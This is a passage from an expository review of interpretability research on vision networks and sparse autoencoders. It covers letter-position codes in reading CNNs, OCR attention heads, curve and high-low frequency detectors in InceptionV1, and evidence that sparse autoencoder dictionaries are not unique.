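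These codes serve the same purpose here as the engineers' lists, since people wrote them down before examining a network. Most models of reading were built on the assumption that letter-position detectors existed, with no account of how they could be computed from an image.

Hannagan and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on photographs and then on written words in a single script. Two members of that team, Agrawal and Dehaene, later ran a larger study, *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024). They report that a positional code matched the responses of the 2021 network's word-selective units better than bigrams did.

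### Which code the networks learned

Agrawal and Dehaene used CORnet-Z, a network with four convolutional stages named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. A final layer, avgIT, averages each IT map over the whole image. They first trained the network on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then continued training with 1,000 words added as categories. Each word had 1,300 training images that varied in position, size, font and, for English and French, case. The test images used different fonts.

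Thirty-five networks learned to read French, English, Chinese, Telugu, Malayalam or one of two bilingual combinations. Their accuracy on words ranged from 87.5 percent in English to 95.5 percent in Telugu. Learning to read hardly affected their accuracy on photographs, which fell from 36.8 to 36.4 percent.

The researchers classed a unit as word-selective if it responded much more strongly to words than to faces, houses, bodies and tools. The networks had an average of about four such units in the final layer before learning to read, and between 40 and 100 afterwards.

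To find out what these units encode in the French networks, the researchers described each of 1,000 words by 208 numbers, one for each combination of 26 letters and eight positions. They then tried to predict each unit's activation as a weighted sum of these numbers. They compared three ways to count positions, shown here for the word WORD:

| Way of counting | W | O | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
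| From the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| From the centre | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| From the nearer end | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Counting from the nearer end gave the best predictions. The units were also more precise for the first and last two letters than for the middle ones. Human readers similarly notice changes better near the ends of a word.

Another test separated a letter's place in the word from its place in the image. For each unit, the researchers found the letters it responded to most and least. If these were o and x, they showed the network the strings oxxx, xoxx, xxox and xxxo, each at five locations. A unit that encodes "second letter" should respond to xoxx at every location, while a unit tied to one spot in the image should respond to a different string each time the word moves.

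| Layer | Tied to a place in the image | Tied to a place in the word |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | None |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| avgIT | 3.4% | 83.1% |

Other units responded to their letter anywhere in the word or had mixed patterns. The percentages cover only word-selective units, which made up 0.02 percent of the units in V1 and 13.6 percent of those in avgIT.

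### How the network finds a letter's place

A V2 unit receives only a small part of the image, so it can't detect how far a letter is from the start of a long word. Agrawal and Dehaene suspected that such units detect a letter next to a blank space, and they checked this by spacing out the letters, as in "x o x". Units in V2 and V4 then responded to their preferred letter in the middle of the string too, because it had a space beside it. One V2 unit responded to a J whenever a space came before it. In IT, units that preferred the first letter still responded only to the first letter.

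The researchers call the simpler detectors space bigrams, because they respond to a pair of characters of which one is a space. Their connections suggest how the network builds the rest of the code:

1. Some early filters respond to coarse patterns, which mark where a word begins and ends, and others respond to the fine details of letters.
2. V2 and V4 units combine the two, giving detectors such as "a round letter just after a space".
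3. An IT unit for the first letter adds up many of these detectors from different locations, together with units that identify the letter more precisely.
4. An IT unit for a middle letter takes input from letter detectors, while space bigrams reduce its activation. It therefore stays quiet when the letter is at either end.

Psychologists had already proposed the kind of code found in the final layer, which is based on letters and their positions. The space bigrams were less expected. Earlier theories included pairs of letters but did not treat the space as a character, although it is the most common one in French and English text, at about 20 percent.

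The architecture explains part of this result. Because avgIT averages over the whole image, it discards nearly all information about where a letter was, which rules out a code based on places in the image. If IT had only detected letters, FORM and FROM would have produced almost the same averages, so the network needed some code for relative position. Bigrams would also have distinguished the two words, so the architecture doesn't explain why training led to a code for letter positions within the word instead.

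"R in second place" is only an approximate description of most units. Many respond to several letters, and Agrawal and Dehaene expect that a unit for the letter O might also respond to a picture of a ball. They describe a word's code as a pattern over many units. The position test used only two letters per unit, so it is better evidence of which places a unit prefers than of the full set of shapes it responds to. The evidence for the proposed mechanism also comes from responses and connection weights. A causal test would be to switch off the space bigrams and check whether the network begins to confuse FORM with FROM.

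### Components that read text in vision-language models

The transformers that now transcribe whole pages rely on components called attention heads. For each position it processes, a head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on and adds up information from them in those proportions. Researchers can therefore see which patches of the image each head uses while the model transcribes a page.

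Some of the evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Written words can mislead it, so CLIP may label a photograph of a dog as a cat if someone writes "cat" on it. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces this weakness to 4.5 to 10.1 percent of the attention heads in five versions of the model. Disabling these heads also made CLIP much worse at recognising words, as one would expect if they are involved in reading.

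*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) likewise finds that individual heads deal overwhelmingly with either written text or the scene. Directing the text-reading heads away from patches that contain text improved accuracy on misleading images by up to 46.9 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1 percent. These heads therefore have the causal role that the description "reads text" implies.

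Researchers disagree about whether such heads are specialised for images of text. Language models have retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage earlier in the text and help copy it into the answer. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do the same with text in images, which they called OCR heads, and concluded that these were distinct from retrieval heads. Disabling 20 OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, but barely changed its score on one set of ordinary text questions, from 58.0 to 56.8. Disabling 20 retrieval heads lowered the document score less, to 67.1, and the text score much more, to 36.4.

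Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked the heads of the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B twice, by how well each head followed the text during a full transcription and by how well it copied from ordinary text. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 heads appeared in both rankings, depending on whether the model was transcribing text, tables or formulas. Chance would produce an overlap of about one, since the model has 336 heads.

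Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Baek and colleagues divided the number of heads on both the OCR and retrieval lists by the number on at least one, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B. They also found 91 percent more OCR heads than retrieval heads, on average across models. At that ratio, the measure can't exceed about 0.52, even if every retrieval head is also an OCR head. The two teams also used different models and tasks, and finding one answer in a document differs from transcribing all of it.

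Disabling the top 20 retrieval heads in the smaller model raised its text transcription error from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 means a perfect copy. Huangfu and colleagues then tested what information the shared heads carry, using pairs of images that differed in a single character. They replaced what the heads received from that character's patches with the information from the other image, and the model's scores shifted strongly towards the other character. Replacing information from unrelated patches had almost no effect. The shift wasn't large enough to change the model's answer, so other components must also contribute.

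These heads have a short description, "copies the next piece of text", but it isn't on the engineers' list of features. A mechanism that copies from both typed text and pictures of text is better classed as unanticipated. The architecture makes copying easy, but it doesn't require the same heads to copy from both. We also can't learn from these heads which strokes or loops distinguish one character from another, because they pass on information that earlier layers extracted from the pixels.

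Further training for OCR seems to adjust this mechanism rather than replace it. Huangfu and colleagues compared two general models with versions specialised for OCR and found that 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same for each kind of content. The size of each head's contribution changed more than the set of heads used for reading.

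## What the units of image classifiers detect

Agrawal and Dehaene's networks learned to classify photographs before they learned to read. In such image classifiers, first-layer units are the easiest to study because their weights act directly on pixels. For units in higher layers, researchers have to use experiments to work out what each one responds to.

### Edges and colours in the first layer

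A first-layer filter has one weight for each red, green and blue value in its patch, so researchers can draw it as a small colour picture. In convolutional networks trained on photographs, most of these pictures are of two kinds. Some have a colour beside its near opposite, such as blue beside yellow, and respond where one gives way to the other. Others are Gabor filters, with light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. In one dimension, the formula for a Gabor filter is

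g(x) = exp(−x²/2s²) cos(kx)

The cosine produces the stripes, and k sets how close together they are. The bell curve in front makes them fade, and s sets how quickly.

Olah and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. They found these filters, along with color-contrast detectors, in every vision model they examined. InceptionV1's filters are messy, and the team guesses that this is because too little of the training signal reached the first layer.

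Both these filters and the patterns that sparse coding learns resemble the patterns that drive cells in the visual cortex. Lindsay (2020) points out in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that engineers modelled the architecture of convolutional networks on the visual system, so only similarities that nobody built in count as evidence that the two work alike. The stripes are such a similarity, because training set the weights. However, Lindsay also cites a comparison that found differences in orientation tuning, which is how a cell's or unit's response changes with the angle of a pattern.

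Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, which the next layer can combine. For example, the kernels (−1, 1) and (1, −1), each followed by a ReLU, give outputs of 10 and 0 for the pixels (0, 10), and outputs of 0 and 10 for (10, 0). A second-layer unit that adds the two outputs therefore gives 10 for both edges. InceptionV1's second layer contains units of this kind, which respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. HOG has the same property by design, because it treats opposite gradient directions as one.

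Networks don't learn Gabor filters from every kind of image. The digit network in Nielsen's book didn't, and most of the kernels trained in *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) didn't become Gabor filters either. The researchers started from an open-source program that identifies people by the texture of the iris, using hand-designed Gabor kernels of three sizes. They trained replacements twice, once from random weights and once from the Gabor kernels, and got similar kernels both times. The smallest became edge detectors, the middle ones became blob detectors, and only the largest had some Gabor properties.

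A vision transformer uses a learned layer to convert each image patch into numbers, instead of sliding small filters across the image. The researchers who introduced this design in 2020 examined the principal components of that layer's weights and found patterns that could plausibly serve as building blocks for the fine detail within a patch. Those components describe the filters as a group. There is less reason to expect clear patterns in individual filters than in AlexNet's, because no ReLU follows the patch layer to tie features to single units. Some newer convolutional networks have adopted the patch layer, and *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reports that it learns Gabor-like filters in those networks.

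### A few shapes for thousands of kernels

Above the first layer, weights are usually much harder to interpret. An ordinary convolution kernel is a stack of grids, one for each channel in the layer below, and a single grid means little without the others. Babaiee and colleagues looked at random grids from three well-known networks with such kernels and saw no structure in them.

Many newer networks use depthwise convolution, which splits the work into two steps. The first slides a separate grid over each channel. The second mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. With 96 channels and 7 by 7 grids, this reduces the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920. The split also confines every comparison between neighbouring positions to a single grid, which people can examine by itself.

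Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained depthwise kernels in each of two sizes. For each size, they trained a network to compress a kernel into a single number and rebuild it from that number. They then varied the number to produce a spectrum of typical shapes, and named the ten most prominent by eye. The most common had a bright centre and a dark surround, or the reverse. Others looked like crosses, or shaded from dark to light, a pattern that responds to edges.

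Most of these are rediscovered features. Subtracting a strong blur from a weaker one, as SIFT does in its first stage, gives the pattern with a bright centre and a dark surround. The crosses are less familiar, though they dominate the final layer of the network that Babaiee and colleagues studied most closely. The team could approximate them by adding two perpendicular ridges, but they know of no exact formula and no clear reason for the shape.

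The spectrum covered 98 percent of the kernels in one version of the network ConvNeXt V2, but only 79 percent in MogaNet and 57 percent in ConvMixer. The criterion was also generous, since a 7 by 7 kernel counted as covered if its similarity to some shape in the spectrum was above 0.7, where 1 means identical. At 0.7, the shape leaves about half of the variation in the kernel's weights unexplained.

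Replacing the kernels is a better test of whether the unexplained part matters. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, had argued that the filters in deep layers stay general instead of specialising in particular classes, and further work reduced them to eight. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, wrote a formula for each of the eight. Four subtract neighbouring positions after a slight blur, two do the same over a wider area, one sharpens and one blurs. The researchers used these formulas in two ways:

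| Version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy on ImageNet, first guess |
|---|---|
| Learned kernels | 82.8% |
| Each learned kernel replaced by the closest of the eight, with no retraining | 65.7% |
| The eight fixed in place while the other weights trained | 82.5% |

The second row is better evidence of what the original network had learned, because nothing else in the network could adapt to the change. The network kept most of its accuracy, so the formulas capture much of what the kernels do, but it lost 17 points because the formulas omit some details. The third row shows that a network can work with eight hand-written filters at every depth. But Lindeberg and colleagues used a trained network to decide which of the eight to use in each position, and the other weights started from an earlier round of training.

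Researchers cannot tell what a unit detects from the shape of its kernel. In a deep layer, a centre-surround kernel acts on the map of some earlier channel, which might respond to fur or to wheels. The same few shapes can therefore be used to detect many different features, so researchers have to identify those features by studying how units respond.

### Curve detectors

The best-studied example is a set of ten units in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1, the Google network that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. Each unit responds to curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Engineers had designed curve detectors long before, including the arc detectors in Denker's zip-code reader. Denker's program worked on thinned black strokes, whereas these units find curves in colour photographs. The team that studied the units considers this arguably an unsolved problem for hand-written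 methods.

To find out what activates a unit, the team synthesised images for it. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. For these units, the result was always a curve, even when the program also rewarded images for differing from one another. Because the program changes pixels only to raise the activation, this is evidence that curves cause the response rather than merely accompany it. However, the method shows only what activates a unit most strongly.

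Photographs can be used to check a unit's more ordinary behaviour. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated unit 379 of the layer (3b:379) contained clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Multiplying each of the unit's weights by the activation it applies to gives that input's contribution. But the largest contributions came from the curves in the pictures.

One member of the team then labelled over 800 images by hand without knowing how active the unit was on each. He sampled them from every level of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. Images that strongly activated the unit almost always contained curves, but strong activations are rare. The unit is active in about 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and he noticed no curve in many of the weak cases.

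How much this matters depends on whether we count cases or add up activation. Suppose a unit is active on ten patches. Eight contain no curve and produce an activation of 5 each, while two contain a curve and produce an activation of 40 each. Curves make up 20 percent of the active patches but contribute 80 of the 120 points of activation, or 67 percent. When we add up activation for 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the expected total.

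The team attributed the remaining 45 percent to labelling errors and noise. They re-examined some of the images without a labelled curve, this time with the contributions displayed, and found subtle curves in many of them. A sceptic could reply that someone expecting curves will find faint ones in most photographs. "Curve detector" describes the strong activations well, but the evidence is less clear for the weak ones.

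The team also measured tuning curves, which plot a unit's activation against one property of the image. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector's activation fell smoothly while the next detector's rose. Together, the ten units cover most orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to look for features that fill the gaps.

Drawing curves let the team vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had weaker effects than curves, and a corner's effect grew as the team rounded it off.

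Two results fit the description less well. Some barely visible changes in a drawn curve's angle or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations, so visible shape alone can't predict it exactly. The units also respond more strongly when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team proposed several explanations for this preference but did not settle on one. Such lines may be useful evidence of a real curve, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or the preference may be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors.

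### Setting the weights by hand

The weights of the curve detectors have a readable pattern. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each curve detector to each detector for smaller curves in an earlier layer. Where the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later detector adds up evidence from small curves placed end to end along the larger one. The weights are negative for small curves that bend the opposite way.

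Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this understanding to write a curve detector from scratch. They worked upward from the pixels:

1. Gabor filters respond to short edges at many angles.
2. The next stages add up edges that lie end to end, which produces detectors for lines and for small curves.
3. The last stage adds up lines and small curves along a larger arc.

Every stage contains rotated copies of the same few designs, which greatly reduces the number of separate decisions needed to set the weights. The copy of the network still has about 50,000 weights, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, and the researcher set them without looking at the original network's values.

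The copy's activations approximated those of the learned units on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. Shah adds that the copy did not handle varied colours and textures as the original does. The researchers therefore understood the detector's geometry better than what makes it reliable in photographs. The copy's success on drawn curves is still stronger evidence than a description that merely fits the unit's responses, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have produced a detector that didn't work.

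### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Most people would not have expected a vision network to have such units, though they could have guessed that it would detect curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1, found during a survey of the network's early layers. The photographs that activate them most include ones of a hummingbird's tiny head feathers and the mesh of a microphone, both in focus against a blurred background.

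Their circuit is simple. The layer below has one group of units that respond to fine textures and another that respond to coarse ones, largely regardless of the texture's angle. Every high-low detector draws on the same two groups and differs from the others only in where it places the positive and negative weights. If F is the activation for fine texture and C the activation for coarse texture, a detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" computes roughly

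F(left) − F(right) + C(right) − C(left)

If each activation is 1 when its texture is present and 0 otherwise, feathers on the left and blurred sky on the right give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Feathers on both sides, or sky on both sides, give 0. Swapping the feathers and sky gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect some kind of boundary. A vertical boundary unit, for example, has positive weights for both "fine on the left" and "fine on the right", and combines them with evidence from edges, colour contrasts and line ends. Negative weights also help, because an unchanging texture suggests that the object continues.

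The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the units were all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. AlexNet also seemed to develop some when trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The units are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, many of which have blurred backgrounds.

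These units count as unanticipated because nobody had singled out a change from fine to coarse texture as a feature for finding blurred backgrounds. But engineers already had a general method, the scattering transform, that could measure something close. Its second set of wavelets measures how the strength of a fine pattern varies across the image, which covers such a change. Whether a feature counts as unanticipated therefore depends partly on how specifically engineers must have described it beforehand.

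### Similar cells in mice

In 2020, Olah and colleagues raised the possibility that artificial networks could reveal features that biologists would then find in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Olah and colleagues wrote that such a discovery would be extremely strong evidence that different systems learn the same features.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found cells that fit the suggestion fairly well. They recorded thousands of cells while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses. They then used the network to synthesise 20 images for each cell that should all activate it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. When they showed these images to the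 same mice, the cells responded about 75 percent as strongly as they did to the single best image, compared with the 85 percent the network had predicted.

For many cells, the images had one part where the cell responded to any piece of a certain texture and another where it needed a particular pattern in a fixed place. Images built this way produced 86 percent of the response to the original set, while images made entirely of shifting texture produced 31 percent. In a random sample of 1,200 cells, about three quarters preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

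Ding and colleagues compare these cells to high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is not exact, because the coarse side of a mouse cell requires a fixed pattern, whereas InceptionV1's detectors use general texture units for both sides.

The evidence that the cells help to find boundaries is less direct. The researchers took photographs of birds, filled the bird and the background with different striped patterns, and searched for the piece of image that most activated each cell. For 99 percent of cells, this piece contained a boundary, and in most of those cases the stripes differed in width. But they ran this search on the predictive network and did not show the striped images to mice. A convolutional network might respond more strongly to boundaries than the real cells do. The evidence for the two-part structure is stronger, since the researchers tested it on the animals.

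A cell that responds to a change of texture doesn't necessarily pick out objects. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* found no cell in three visual areas of mice that consistently signalled a figure against its background when the textures changed. Ding and colleagues note that it would be important to look for two-part cells in primates too. For now, the discovery of these cells in mice supports the idea that a convolutional network and a mouse can arrive at a similar feature, but it is weak evidence about human vision.

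### One unit for dogs, another for cats and cars

Higher layers of InceptionV1 contain units for parts of animals and objects. One responds to dog heads facing in any direction, and Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it. Over several layers, the network keeps separate detectors for heads facing left and right that reduce each other's activation. A later unit then responds to heads facing either way, which people call by the same name even though their pixels are quite different.

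Unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, also covers several cases, but no single name fits them all. Images synthesised to activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts. This list of three is a short description of the unit and may predict fairly well when it is active. But we can't tell from the list what a particular activation means, and the same ambiguity applies to later layers if they use this unit alone.

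A car detector in an earlier layer suggests how such mixtures arise. This unit responds to windows above wheels and seems to detect only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a case of superposition.

A small version has two units, u₁ = L + K and u₂ = R + K, where L is a left-facing dog head, R is a right-facing one and K is a car. Each is 1 if present and 0 if not. A later unit that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) gives 1 for a car alone and 0 for either dog head alone. Another that computes ReLU(u₁ − u₂) gives 1 for a left-facing head alone and 0 for a car alone. Later units can therefore recover both features, although each original unit responds to both a dog head and a car. The method fails if the two heads appear together, because u₁ and u₂ are then both 1, as they are for a car.

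The cat and car unit is therefore poor evidence for features that people can't describe. It may combine three nameable features that would be easy to recognise if separated. The layer that contains the curve detectors has better candidates. The team found many units there that were too complex to describe as edges or textures but not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be early steps toward detecting parts of animals but still responded to many other things. These units could also be mixtures, or features without a short description.

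### From chosen units to typical ones

The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors are 25 of the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. The researchers sorted many of the other units into families, such as line detectors and fur detectors, and describe some of these families as categories of convenience. They studied some of these units for only a few minutes, but spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to take about a week.

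The team had good reasons to choose curves, which are easy to draw and only a small step beyond the edge detectors that sceptics already accepted. The units that detect curves also lie close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection. But each of these reasons also makes a unit more likely to have a short description. The curve detectors therefore show that some units above the first layer can be named, but not how many. The high-low frequency detectors are somewhat better evidence, because researchers found them in a survey without looking for them specifically.

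The comparisons between networks are similarly selective. Searching AlexNet for a counterpart to a known InceptionV1 unit can show that the two networks share a feature, but not how many of AlexNet's units have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universal features anecdotal. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies.

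Thousands of hours of looking at neurons gave the team real experience, but not a measurement of the share of units that people can name. To estimate that share, researchers would have to either pick units at random, describe each one and test the descriptions on new images, or score every unit in a layer by the same procedure.

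## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a unique set of features

InceptionV1's unit that responds to both cats and cars may mix several nameable features, each lying along a direction that combines several units. Many researchers search for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which don't require anyone to specify the features in advance.

### From two units to three features

If x is the list of a layer's activations for one input, a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary by computing

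f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder, in the first line, calculates how much of each dictionary item, or latent, the input needs. The decoder, in the second, multiplies each amount in f by that latent's direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results. Training sets W, D and the biases b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active latents, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. Each direction is fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the amounts. A dictionary often has 32 or more latents for every unit. Some newer versions, called Top-K, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

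The two-unit example with dog heads and cars shows how this can separate mixed features. A left-facing head gives the activations (1, 0), a right-facing head gives (0, 1) and a car gives (1, 1). Three latents can describe all of these exactly:

| Latent | Encoder | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | ReLU(u₁ − u₂) | (1, 0) |
| Right-facing head | ReLU(u₂ − u₁) | (0, 1) |
| Car | ReLU(1.41u₁ + 1.41u₂ − 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) |

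For a car, only the third latent is active, at 1.41, which gives 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) and a penalty of 1.41λ. Without this latent, the other two would each have to be active at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours a separate latent for cars, although neither unit detects only cars.

### Curve detectors between the known ones

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. In the layer with the curve detectors, some latents closely matched them, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton checked this with drawn curves of many angles and sizes, as an earlier team had done for the original detectors.

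The autoencoders also separated some features that were mixed in a single unit. One unit responds to object boundaries, but more strongly when one side has fur. The dictionary had one latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. A second unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split into a latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents grew stronger.

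These results support the idea that a layer can contain nameable features that no single unit shows. Gorton gives examples of such features but did not measure how common they are. In the double-curve test, the dictionary changed with λ, and the main reason to prefer a larger λ is that its latents are easier to name. Someone who wants to know whether a network's features are nameable can't choose between dictionaries for that reason.

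### Splitting and absorption

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A list is atomic if none of its features breaks down into others.

One of their examples shows why an autoencoder might not find a unique set of features. Suppose a layer represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). These are the same three points as for the dog heads and the car, so a third latent again lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. The third latent represented a real feature in the car example, but here it only duplicates a combination of the other two. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every object, but a larger dictionary can lower the penalty by using nine, one for each combination.

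Larger dictionaries also divide broad latents into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, in which one latent was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm because the two latents together still cover the letter.

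Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another latent in Gemma seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", which has its own latent. The two features form a hierarchy, because every "short" starts with S. If their directions are at right angles, using two separate latents for this word gives a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "short" that also includes the S direction gives a penalty of 1.41λ, provided the general S latent is inactive.

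Chanin and colleagues checked that this had happened. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much in the S direction as the general latent does, but it is about five times as active on this word, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less likely to give the right first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the S direction from the latent.

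They also reproduced absorption in a small artificial case with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, broader one, the broader feature's latent was inactive exactly when the narrower feature was present. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

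In a digit network, the same effect could produce a loop latent that responds to every 0, 6 and 8 but to no 9, because a latent for whole 9s has absorbed the loop. The images that most activate the loop latent would all contain loops, so "loop detector" would seem an accurate name. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use loops to recognize 9s.

### Missing latents and divisible ones

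To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, the latent captured information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increased, both dictionaries already captured the same information, and the latent had to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

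Both cases were common. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary did worse on the inputs that activated these latents, so it had missed information and not just divided it differently.

To test whether latents could be broken into smaller parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from about four items in a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the items that made up a latent picked the correct latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

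However, the components explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so part of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. The experiment still shows that many latents share parts, which atomic features would not do.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Even when the dictionary size is fixed, training starts from random values that depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and compared the results. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner,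 with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Training more dictionaries matched more of the latents, but slowly. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

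The latents that appeared in only one run were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but some had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some nameable features that another run would find.

Autoencoders trained with the penalty λ Σ fᵢ agreed more than Top-K ones. Longer training increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies, which used the penalty and smaller dictionaries, had reported that more than 90 percent of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

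Latents that fail to recur also seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear when training was repeated with a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or punctuation.

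Groups of the unstable latents occupied the same few dimensions of the layer from one seed to the next, and only their directions within those dimensions changed. Similarly, slant and thickness can be rotated into two mixed factors because the data determine the plane but not the axes within it.

### Comparisons with random baselines

The evidence so far that latents are real features is that people can describe them and that changing them changes the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether autoencoders that had learned almost nothing would pass the same tests.

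The first test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9 percent, but BatchTopK, one of the other three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. BatchTopK differs from Top-K mainly in applying its limit on active features to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each input, so a small change in the rule can decide whether an autoencoder finds the right features.

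One study trained autoencoders on real data from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. One test had a language model describe each latent from the texts that most activated it, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were about 90 percent accurate for full autoencoders and 87 percent for the restricted version. Another test replaced the latents for one city with those for another. A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak.

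| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

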